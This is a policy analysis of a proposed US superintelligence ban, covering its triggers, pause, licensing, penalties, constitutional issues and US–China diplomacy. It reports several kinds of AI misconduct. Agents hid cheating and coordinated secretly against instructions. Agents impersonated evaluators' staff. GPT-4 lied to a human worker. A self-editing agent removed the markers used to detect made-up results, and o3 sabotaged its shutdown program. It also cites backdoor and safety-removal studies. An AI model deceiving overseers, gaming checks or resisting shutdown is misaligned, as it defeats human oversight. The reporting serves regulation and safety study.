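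Evidence now also comes from outside staged tests. Axios reported that in the July breach, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. In October 2026, during another organization's evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI said the agents got no private data. The July messages are stronger evidence because a model's false statement is often just an error, but these agents had described the rule they were breaking.

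The *capacity* to deceive humans is far too broad a legal trigger, though. In tests before its 2023 release, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Any chatbot that can write a convincing villain or bluff at cards also has this capacity. Taken literally, a ban based on it would cover nearly every language model of the past several years, including many far below the threshold for the pause.

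A law could instead base its trigger on how often a model deceives the people in charge of it without being told to. This would be much fairer, but it creates a sampling problem. Suppose a model deceives them once in every 1,000 tasks. If evaluators try 300 tasks, the chance that they see no deception is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. They would need roughly 3,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. A company running 1,000 copies would have about one case each time every copy finished a task. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which a deceptive model might not do.

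### Modifying itself

The self-modification characteristic comes closest to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), the process that supporters of a ban fear most, in which each model helps build a more capable successor. Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X in November, and when an interviewer asked how that would work, he pointed to the bill. But the term appears in the bill only once and without a definition, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) noted.

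The bill's drafters would need to say what a model has to change to meet the trigger. An agent changes how it will behave when it saves notes for its next task, and also when it rewrites the software that connects it to tools and checks its work. In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly edited its own software. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent, though the trained model inside it never changed. In one experiment, it also removed the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results. A trigger limited to changes in the trained model would have missed all of this, while a rule against any change would cover agents that only keep notes.

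Evaluators can also measure how good a model is at AI research by asking it to speed up a training program or improve a small model, then comparing its results with those of human engineers. The comparison depends heavily on how much time each side gets. Short tasks favor AI because a model can try dozens of ideas while a person is still reading the code. A model can therefore look superhuman on a two-hour task but be mediocre over a month.

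Evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is a sign of a feedback loop, although people were still directing the work. That same month, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch's work differs from building frontier models, but the result suggests that models that solve well-defined problems quickly cannot yet replace researchers.

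A company could also automate nearly everything and have a person click "approve" at each step, so that formally no model would be modifying itself. An inspector would learn more by asking how much of the work people did and whether they ever rejected a change the model proposed.

### Choosing a trigger for each purpose

Compute is the only one of these triggers that can start a pause, because it is the only one a company can know before training. It would work better if the law counted compute used for reinforcement learning, covered distilled models separately, and let an agency lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Even then, compute should not be the only test of danger, since DeepSeek-R1 was under the threshold and many unremarkable models are over it. A compute threshold is also a good way to decide who must register or open their labs to testers, and it can be set lower for these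 purposes because mistakes there do little harm.

Weapons tests are better suited to decisions about release. A model that would help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous mainly when novices can use it, and its developer can keep it in the lab, restrict who uses it or train it to refuse. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. No one can recall the weights once they are published, so the model has to be tested before then.

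Tests for deception should determine how much to trust the other tests. If a model has misled its evaluators even a few times, a reassuring score on weapons or research ability means less, and it is sensible to supervise the model more closely and test it more. Holding an engineer criminally liable because a model was able to lie would be harsh.

A model's ability to automate research or improve itself is the best reason to stop a project midway. To detect that ability in time, evaluators would need to test saved copies of the model during training, perhaps each time the total compute grew fourfold. A project that started at 10²⁵ operations would pause for tests at 4 × 10²⁵, 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ before it reached 10²⁷. The intervals would have to shrink if the model was speeding up its own development, because each fourfold step could then bring a larger jump in ability than the one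 before.

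## What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply these definitions and triggers through permits, inspections and criminal penalties. Parts of it would take effect as soon as the president signed it. The rest requires a government department that does not exist yet, so much of the bill's practical effect depends on how long that delay lasts and who can end it.

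### From announcement to bill

Sanders had already tried two other ways of restraining the industry in 2026. On 25 March he introduced a data center moratorium, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). On 18 June he proposed giving the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If Congress passed both the ownership plan and the ban, the public would own half of companies that the government might have to shut down, and strict safety rules would reduce the value of its shares. Governments do manage such conflicts (Norway regulates an oil company in which it owns a majority), but public ownership would give officials a reason to be lenient.

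When Sanders and Casar announced the ban on 3 September, the bill was still "forthcoming legislation", and Axios thought its support was hard to judge without the full text. Sanders hosted a briefing with experts for his colleagues in the middle of the month, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), ABC News' copy of an Associated Press story by Cappelletti. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, six weeks before the midterms. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said that day, according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

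Roll Call and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) give the most detailed accounts of the finished text. Some other provisions are known only from the sponsors' documents of 3 September and may have changed since, as the definition of superintelligence apparently did.

### The ban and the pause

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. In Sanders and Casar's words, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy it. Because the ban covers development, a company could break the law without selling or releasing the system.

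It is less clear whether the ban would bind the government. American courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption against the Postal Service in 2019. "Entity" is broader, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means only private organizations. Sanders's worry about a system that acts independently of human control applies no matter who builds it, so a careful drafter would name the military and intelligence agencies in the bill.

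The pause would begin immediately and cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reported. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so the pause could last forever if "fully staffed" is read literally, or end after a few dozen appointments if it is read loosely. Lawyers can also dispute whether almost any rule is clear.

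Past agencies suggest that the wait would last years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law in 2002, but it took over offices that already existed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had to build more from scratch, took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director. Writing rules could add to the wait. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. An AI department might move faster because whole companies would be waiting for it, but it would also have to hire engineers whom those companies pay several times a normal government salary.

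The president would largely control when the pause ended. A president could end it quickly by filling the posts with friendly officials and publishing a few short rules, or prolong it by leaving the posts empty. If the president stalled, companies could sue, since federal law lets courts order an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed, but judges are usually patient with agencies. Congress could limit the president's discretion by listing the rules the department must finish and the number of inspectors it must hire. A fixed end date would be simpler, but the industry could then outlast the pause just by slowing the department down.

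### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the department would be at cabinet level. The president would nominate its secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and could fire the secretary at any time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, instead has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. This design was meant to make the commission harder for a president to control, though Trump fired one of its members in 2025. A secretary could act faster than a commission and argue with the defense secretary as an equal, but would find it hard to refuse a permit that the president wanted granted.

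An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The board has no veto in any published description of the bill. It could still make a bad decision embarrassing if the law required the board to publish its advice and the secretary to respond in writing.

Casar complained on 3 September that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. After the pause, a company would need permission from the department at three stages:

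- A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter. This permission belongs to the company, as a bank's charter does, so the department could presumably look at its security, its finances and its past conduct.
- Before starting work on a system, the company would submit a pre-development plan.
- Before releasing the system to the public, the company would need final approval.

It matters whether a plan can proceed if the department does not respond. Under American drug law, a company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. That rule protects companies from slow officials. For a technology that might escape control, the sponsors would presumably want a plan to remain unapproved until the department responds. But they would then also need to set a deadline, or an understaffed department could extend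 the pause without meaning to.

The last stage may have a gap. If approval is required only before "public deployment", as Roll Call described, a company could use an unapproved model in its own research, as it could under Hawley's testing bill. The department could still catch this through its duty to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", and the ban on precursor characteristics would also apply. But it would be simpler to require approval before a company gives a new model substantial work of its own.

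For monitoring to work, inspectors would need direct access to the records of what the models do, not just the company's reports, and probably other software to search those records. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, one of them wrote, "We've found other agents!" The company's own staff were slow to notice, so an inspector who visited once a month and asked them for news might have missed the breach too.

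### Removing abilities and destroying systems

If monitoring turned up a dangerous ability, the department would supervise its removal. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives "subverting shutdown commands" and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as examples. Engineers usually train a model further until such behavior stops. The behavior often disappears from tests, but the underlying ability may survive. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger, then tried to train the misbehavior out. It persisted, and one method taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. If the department wanted to certify a removal, it would therefore have to try to bring the ability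 back.

Destroying the system is easier, at least while it is still a set of files on its developer's computers. The government has some experience with this. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. For a frontier model, inspectors would have to find the backups, the copies saved during training and any smaller models distilled from it. They would also have to decide what to do about the data and code the company could use to rebuild it. Neither deletion nor an off-switch would help once the system had copied itself elsewhere.

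### One company from enactment to approval

Suppose a lab is on day 60 of training a model on 50,000 H100 chips when the president signs the bill. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The lab plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 116 days. The unfinished model has already used about 10²⁶, ten times the threshold, so the lab has to stop.

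Stopping is technically easy because labs regularly save copies of a model during training. The chips are a bigger problem because, at $2.50 per chip-hour, they cost $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. The lab would probably use them to run its older models for customers or to train smaller models below the threshold.

By contrast, a competitor that had started training on the same chips five days before enactment would have used about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could continue for roughly 19 hours before reaching 10²⁵. Stopping just short of that would leave it with a legal model, though not a very good one. The sponsors also want to punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause, and a prosecutor might call this circumvention. The law should make clear that stopping just below the threshold is not circumvention, just as driving slightly under the speed limit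 is not.

The first lab still has its saved copy. The sponsors would probably want the lab to test that copy for dangerous abilities, but retraining it to fix a flaw looks like development. No department would exist yet to decide whether the lab may do this work, so Congress would have to decide in the bill. Otherwise, a cautious lawyer would tell the safety team to stop work along with everyone else.

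Suppose the department is ready after 18 months, and the lab gets its charter and submits a plan to finish the model. Half the development is already done, so the department cannot review the plan before development began, but its evaluators can test the saved copy before they let training resume.

By then the lab may not want to finish the old model. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept halving every eight months during the pause, the lab could match the planned model with about a fifth of the original compute. Starting again would take about 24 days, compared with 56 to finish the old run. Because researchers test many of their ideas on large models, the pause would probably slow this progress, but it would not stop it. The first models after the pause could therefore be a bigger jump in ability than people were used to. The department should expect this in its first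 month of operation.

If the lab's new model edited the program meant to shut it down during a test near the end of training, the consequences would depend on which of the sponsors' 3 September documents is correct. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this. Under the summary, the company would have to remove the model's ability to subvert shutdown commands, under supervision. The press release says the bill bans systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", so the lab may have committed a crime. Labs would be much more willing to look for this behavior and report it if the summary were correct.

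If the repairs hold up when evaluators attack them, the lab gets final approval and can sell the model. If the department refuses approval, the lab can presumably sue, as companies can over most final decisions by federal agencies. A judge would ask whether the department had followed the law and given adequate reasons, and would usually defer to it on technical facts.

The worst outcome for the lab would be a finding that the model is a superintelligence. An appeal would be pointless if the department had already destroyed the model, but leaving it on the lab's computers for two years of litigation might be dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to encrypt the files, store them offline and give the key to the department or the court until the case ended.

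### Prison and the corporate death penalty

People who violated the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, though ABC News reported that this applies "in some cases". The penalties also cover recklessness, which in criminal law means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. For example, an engineer who ignored test results showing that a model was close to the bill's limits could be guilty.

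A large training run involves hundreds of people, and the published accounts do not make clear which of them could be liable. The chief executive who ordered the run is an obvious candidate, unlike a technician who replaced broken chips. It would be better for the law to limit the heaviest sentences to people with authority over the project, which would also make it easier for junior employees to report a violation without incriminating themselves.

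Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase their summary does not define. It normally means that the state dissolves a company and its assets are sold. But here it could mean only that the department revokes a company's charter to work on advanced AI. Losing the charter would nearly put a company like OpenAI out of business, while Google would survive because most of its revenue comes from advertising.

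Dissolving a company may not eliminate a dangerous model, because the model is a set of files that can be sold. A court that dissolves a company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and the forbidden model might be the most valuable one, so the court would have to deal with it first. The engineers would find jobs at other labs. The court would also have to decide how much of a corporate group to dissolve, because a company could put each risky training run in a small subsidiary and lose very little if the government closed it.

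Mistakes would be hard to correct. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. A large fine or a temporary government takeover would be easier to reverse. But a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a superintelligence might treat any fine it could afford as a cost of doing business.

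### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors defend the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The main statute, the Atomic Energy Act, is harsher. Since Congress amended it in 2004, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

| Law | Conduct | Prison term |
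|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, weapons | Knowingly taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Atomic Energy Act, licensing | Willfully running a reactor or handling weapons-grade material without a license | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to harm the country or help a foreign one |
| Federal criminal code, section 832 | Helping a foreign terrorist power's program for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Up to 20 years |
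| Sanders–Casar bill | Violating the bans or the pause | Up to 20 years |

The bill's maximum penalty is the same as section 832's, so the sponsors may have had that section in mind. But section 832 covers helping terrorists or hostile governments, which makes it a strange model for a law aimed at software companies. The licensing rules are a closer match for most of what the bill covers. A lab that trains an ordinary large model during the pause is more like a company that runs a reactor without a license than like someone who builds a bomb, and the usual maximum penalty for running an unlicensed reactor is half the bill's.

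It is also easier to know what the nuclear statute prohibits. The statute defines an atomic weapon partly by its principal purpose, which must be use as a weapon or the development of one. While no one builds an atomic bomb by accident, a lab might build a superintelligence while trying to make a better office assistant, and its innocent purpose would be no defense. So the comparison supports punishing people who break the ban deliberately, but it gives less support for punishing reckless violators as severely.

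### Vagueness

The Constitution's due process guarantee requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts can strike down a law that leaves people guessing or lets prosecutors decide case by case what counts as a violation. The Sanders–Casar bill is open to this challenge because phrases such as "most domains or tasks" and "sufficient capabilities" have no settled meaning.

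In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The justices' main objection was that judges had to apply this phrase to an imaginary typical version of the crime, but they did not doubt laws that apply such standards to real conduct. An AI company would argue that the ban has the same defect, because a jury would have to imagine an attempt to disempower humanity and guess whether the model would succeed. The government could answer that the model is real, that both sides can test it, and that juries often have to decide what a defendant's device could have done.

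The government could draw another good argument from *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a town's rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia. The Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in rules for businesses, partly because a business can ask the regulator what a rule means before it acts. A company with a charter could do that. But the ban and the pause would start before there was a regulator to ask, and the Court is stricter about vagueness when the penalty is prison.

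A court would probably not throw out the whole bill for vagueness. The 10²⁵ threshold is about as clear as a criminal rule can be, so the pause should survive, though a defendant could still dispute what counts as training. The bans on superintelligence and on precursor characteristics are more vulnerable, so a prosecutor would be wise to bring the first case against a company that the department had already warned in writing.

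### Code as speech

The bill's requirement of approval before release looks a lot like a license to publish, and several American courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code. In the best-known case, which began in the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the license requirement was an unlawful *prior restraint*, meaning that the government had to approve the speech in advance. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, but another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected.

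The usual reply is that code also does things, which the government may regulate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. This reasoning fits the Sanders–Casar bill well. Bernstein's source code also explained a method to other mathematicians, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A company might argue instead that the model's answers are speech, but in 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

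The nuclear comparison comes up here too. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because the danger seemed large enough to justify restricting speech in advance. The order did not keep the information secret. A newspaper printed similar material within months, and the government then dropped the case.

The bill would be safest from a First Amendment challenge if it regulated training, selling and running models, and left researchers free to publish papers about them. The department should also have to decide quickly and defend any refusal in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such safeguards whenever the government licenses speech.

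### Delegation to the department

Congress can't delegate its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in details if it supplies what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle". The Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it even allowed the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of illegal ones, although people can go to prison for selling them. The drug law listed the factors the attorney general had to consider, and an AI law could do the same for an agency.

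Two newer doctrines might cause more trouble. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic importance. The bill gives the department clear authority over advanced AI, so its basic licensing powers should survive. But a secretary who tried to extend them to much smaller models without explicit permission would probably lose in court. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Unless Congress expressly lets the department define "superintelligence" in more detail, a judge with no technical training could reject its interpretation.

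### Dissolving a company that Delaware created

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. States create most American companies and normally dissolve them, so a defendant might argue that the federal government has no power to impose a corporate death penalty. The railroad holding company Northern Securities lost a similar argument in 1904, when it claimed that its New Jersey charter protected it from federal antitrust law. The racketeering law that Congress passed in 1970 goes further, allowing federal courts to order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise" as long as they protect innocent people.

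But Congress can't order Delaware officials to cancel a charter, because the Supreme Court does not let it command state governments. A federal court would have to give its orders to the company and its directors instead.

Under a 1992 law, a bank convicted of money laundering can lose its charter if the federal government issued it. If a state issued the charter, regulators can take away the bank's federal deposit insurance, without which it can hardly operate. The Sanders–Casar bill could work the same way. The department would issue the charters for advanced AI, so it could revoke them without a dispute over federal power to cancel a Delaware corporate charter. Courts could reserve dissolution for companies that defied the revocation order.

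### Existing models, open weights and universities

The pause applies to development, so companies could apparently keep selling advanced models they finished before enactment. After the pause, they would need charters to do so. The precursor ban is the main threat to existing models because it also covers possession and, as Reason pointed out, current models may have some of the forbidden characteristics.

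If the department ordered a company to delete a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the company would probably demand compensation, since the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying. It might not get any. In 2018 the government gave owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Owners sued for compensation and lost, though the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 for a different reason. The bump stock rule included a grace period, but none of the published accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention one.

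Possession is a bigger problem for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Thousands of American companies, universities and hobbyists keep copies of these models, many of which come from China. If one of the models had a precursor characteristic, everyone with a copy could be breaking the law, including people who had forgotten they had one. A requirement that possession be knowing would protect those people. The government could order the large hosting sites to remove the model, but copies abroad would remain.

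A compute threshold could also affect people who make small changes to large open models. If a graduate student spends an afternoon fine-tuning a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the finished model is above the threshold, even though the student used only a tiny share of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A similar rule would let the student continue.

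New open-weight models above the threshold would probably be impossible to license. A company cannot monitor a model or remove its abilities once other people have the weights, so it could not promise the lifelong supervision that the sponsors want. The sponsors have not announced an end to open releases of advanced models in their published statements, but it seems to follow from the bill's other provisions.

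The pause would barely affect universities, because almost none can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The precursor ban would affect their research more, since it has no minimum size. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception, as Hubinger and colleagues did. University researchers also helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edited its own software. Under a literal reading of the ban, anyone who did this work in the United States could be committing a crime, as could a foundation that paid for it.

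An exemption for registered researchers would fix most of this. Scientists who study heroin already register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep the drug locked up and account for what they use. A similar system for AI could require researchers to work on isolated computers and keep their models small. Without an exemption, the bill would hold back some of the research a regulator would need to write its rules.

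### Endorsements and criticism

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, as did some outside experts, according to ABC News. The employees did so as individuals, and their companies did not endorse it. OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe said of superintelligence, "we shouldn’t be playing such games." Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind wrote that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". Taken literally, Scholz's statement supports a shorter ban than the permanent one in the bill, much like the conditional prohibition that signatories called for in 2025.

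These endorsements deserve some weight because the employees know the technology and were supporting a law that could stop their own projects. But the endorsements do not show what most of their colleagues think, since a lab employs hundreds or thousands of people, and an employee who opposed the bill had no particular reason to issue a statement.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has also campaigned for the bill. Most of the published criticism, including that from Castro, Marcus and Reason, concerns the bill's goal or scope. Few critics seem to have examined the conditions for ending the pause, though these would probably matter most to a company partway through training a model.

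## Reaching other countries and checking compliance

The Sanders–Casar bill would bind people and companies in the United States, but researchers can move abroad, and companies can rent computing power almost anywhere. There is a small precedent in biology. In 2001, while George W. Bush was deciding whether the US government should fund embryonic stem cell research, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist in San Francisco, left for Cambridge, where the British government supported the work. Computing power has also been available across borders. After the United States restricted the chips that China could buy, Chinese companies rented chips in other countries' data centers. The Commerce Department moved against such rentals in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

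An American lab could try the same thing during the pause. Courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a company might argue that it could train its next model in the Persian Gulf. Congress could prevent this fairly easily. Nuclear rules already require Americans to get the energy secretary's permission before they help anyone produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, and an AI law could require similar permission for large training runs. That would stop American engineers from helping to build a superintelligence abroad, but it wouldn't stop foreign engineers from building one.

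If nobody can control a superintelligence, one built in Abu Dhabi is as dangerous as one built in California. An American ban might still delay the first superintelligence. Trump said in September that the United States led China "by a lot", and if he is right, stopping the American labs would cause a delay at least until Chinese labs caught up. They might take longer than the lead suggests, because they would have no new American models to learn from. But the delay would be worth little unless governments used it to reach an agreement or scientists used it to solve the control problem.

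### What the bill directs

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Roll Call reported that the new AI department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The international provisions are probably the weakest part of the bill legally. Congress can declare a policy and demand progress reports, but it can't make a president negotiate in earnest. A president who disliked the idea could hold one meeting and report that it had failed.

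Congress has more power over export controls, which it can write into law. They work best when allies cooperate, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. But export controls can undermine the agreements the bill also asks for. If China cannot buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own, in factories that no foreign inspector visits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought its chipmakers were "probably many years behind". An American negotiator could offer better chips in return for inspections, but that offer loses value as Chinese chips improve.

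### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected global control of AI and compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to people who had warned about global warming (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI", relying partly on a UN scientific panel's new report about the breach at Hugging Face. In it, the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

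The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council the next day. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described AI executives pleading with the UN to set controls on the technology they were designing. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them, and the American president had just rejected the idea. The executives also still worried about China. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

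Xi began a state visit to Washington on the day of the briefing. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi, while Rep. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked only for "basic inspections and safety standards". The two presidents agreed to even less. Their governments would hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs".

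The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound closer to a ban than they are. Trump had decided that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, so his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that China had agreed to the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, uses "artificial intelligence". Anyone drafting a treaty to ban superintelligence would have to deal with this, because official American usage now applies the word even to ordinary chatbots.

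By November, Bessent had said that the dialogue existed and that the two sides were setting up the warning channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic AI safeguards, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention one. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

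The two governments have announced no limits on what either may build. The Shenzhen understanding restricts how armies use AI, so both countries could comply with it and still race toward superintelligence. Trump's position has hardly changed, and in Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

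Xi's position is less clear. According to the official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, promising to keep AI under human control forever implies promising not to build one. Xi does not appear to have drawn that conclusion publicly. China has instead promoted a world organization for AI cooperation, which it proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, and its companies are still building more capable models. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action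 together".

Some people have likened the warning channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. That sequence is encouraging, but they had already been negotiating over tests for five years.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The fullest attempt so far is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed safely, and people could keep using the safe AI they already had.

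Under the draft, members would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. They would also prohibit further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ operations. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and move it to a declared site, where inspectors could watch how it was used. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

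Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would reach many universities and small companies. The low threshold makes sense given the training limits. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a single unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

The agreement would also stop research that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to catch. The compute needed for a given ability has been halving about every eight months, so a treaty that controlled only chips would have to keep lowering its thresholds until they covered gaming computers.

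This is also the part that democracies would find hardest to accept. Nuclear physicists have worked under secrecy rules for decades, but this research includes ordinary computer science that people now publish every day. An American law against publishing a more efficient training method would raise the free speech problem in its worst form, since the government would be restricting an idea rather than the operation of a machine. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would presumably refuse to go this far, and they would then have to accept that the ban might not last.

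Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The dialogue announced in September is far from a system in which Chinese inspectors count chips in Texas. A draft is still useful before governments want it, because it shows which inspection tools engineers should start building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests how countries might restrain one another without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage a country that is close to building a superintelligence it could use to dominate others. The rivals might start by spying and covertly damaging a training run, then launch cyberattacks on power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data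 center. Each country would know this, so none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because it requires no signatures and works on a government that would cheat. Trump's remarks help explain why it might work. If Xi believes that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he has a strong reason to stop the United States from winning it.

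The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, though. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a rival would have to judge from outside whether a training run was about to cross the line, and might attack one that wasn't or miss one that was. Sabotage may also set a project back by only a few weeks, because labs save copies of their models. If China destroyed an American data center, the United States might retaliate more severely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to lower these risks through clearer communication between governments and by building data centers far from cities.

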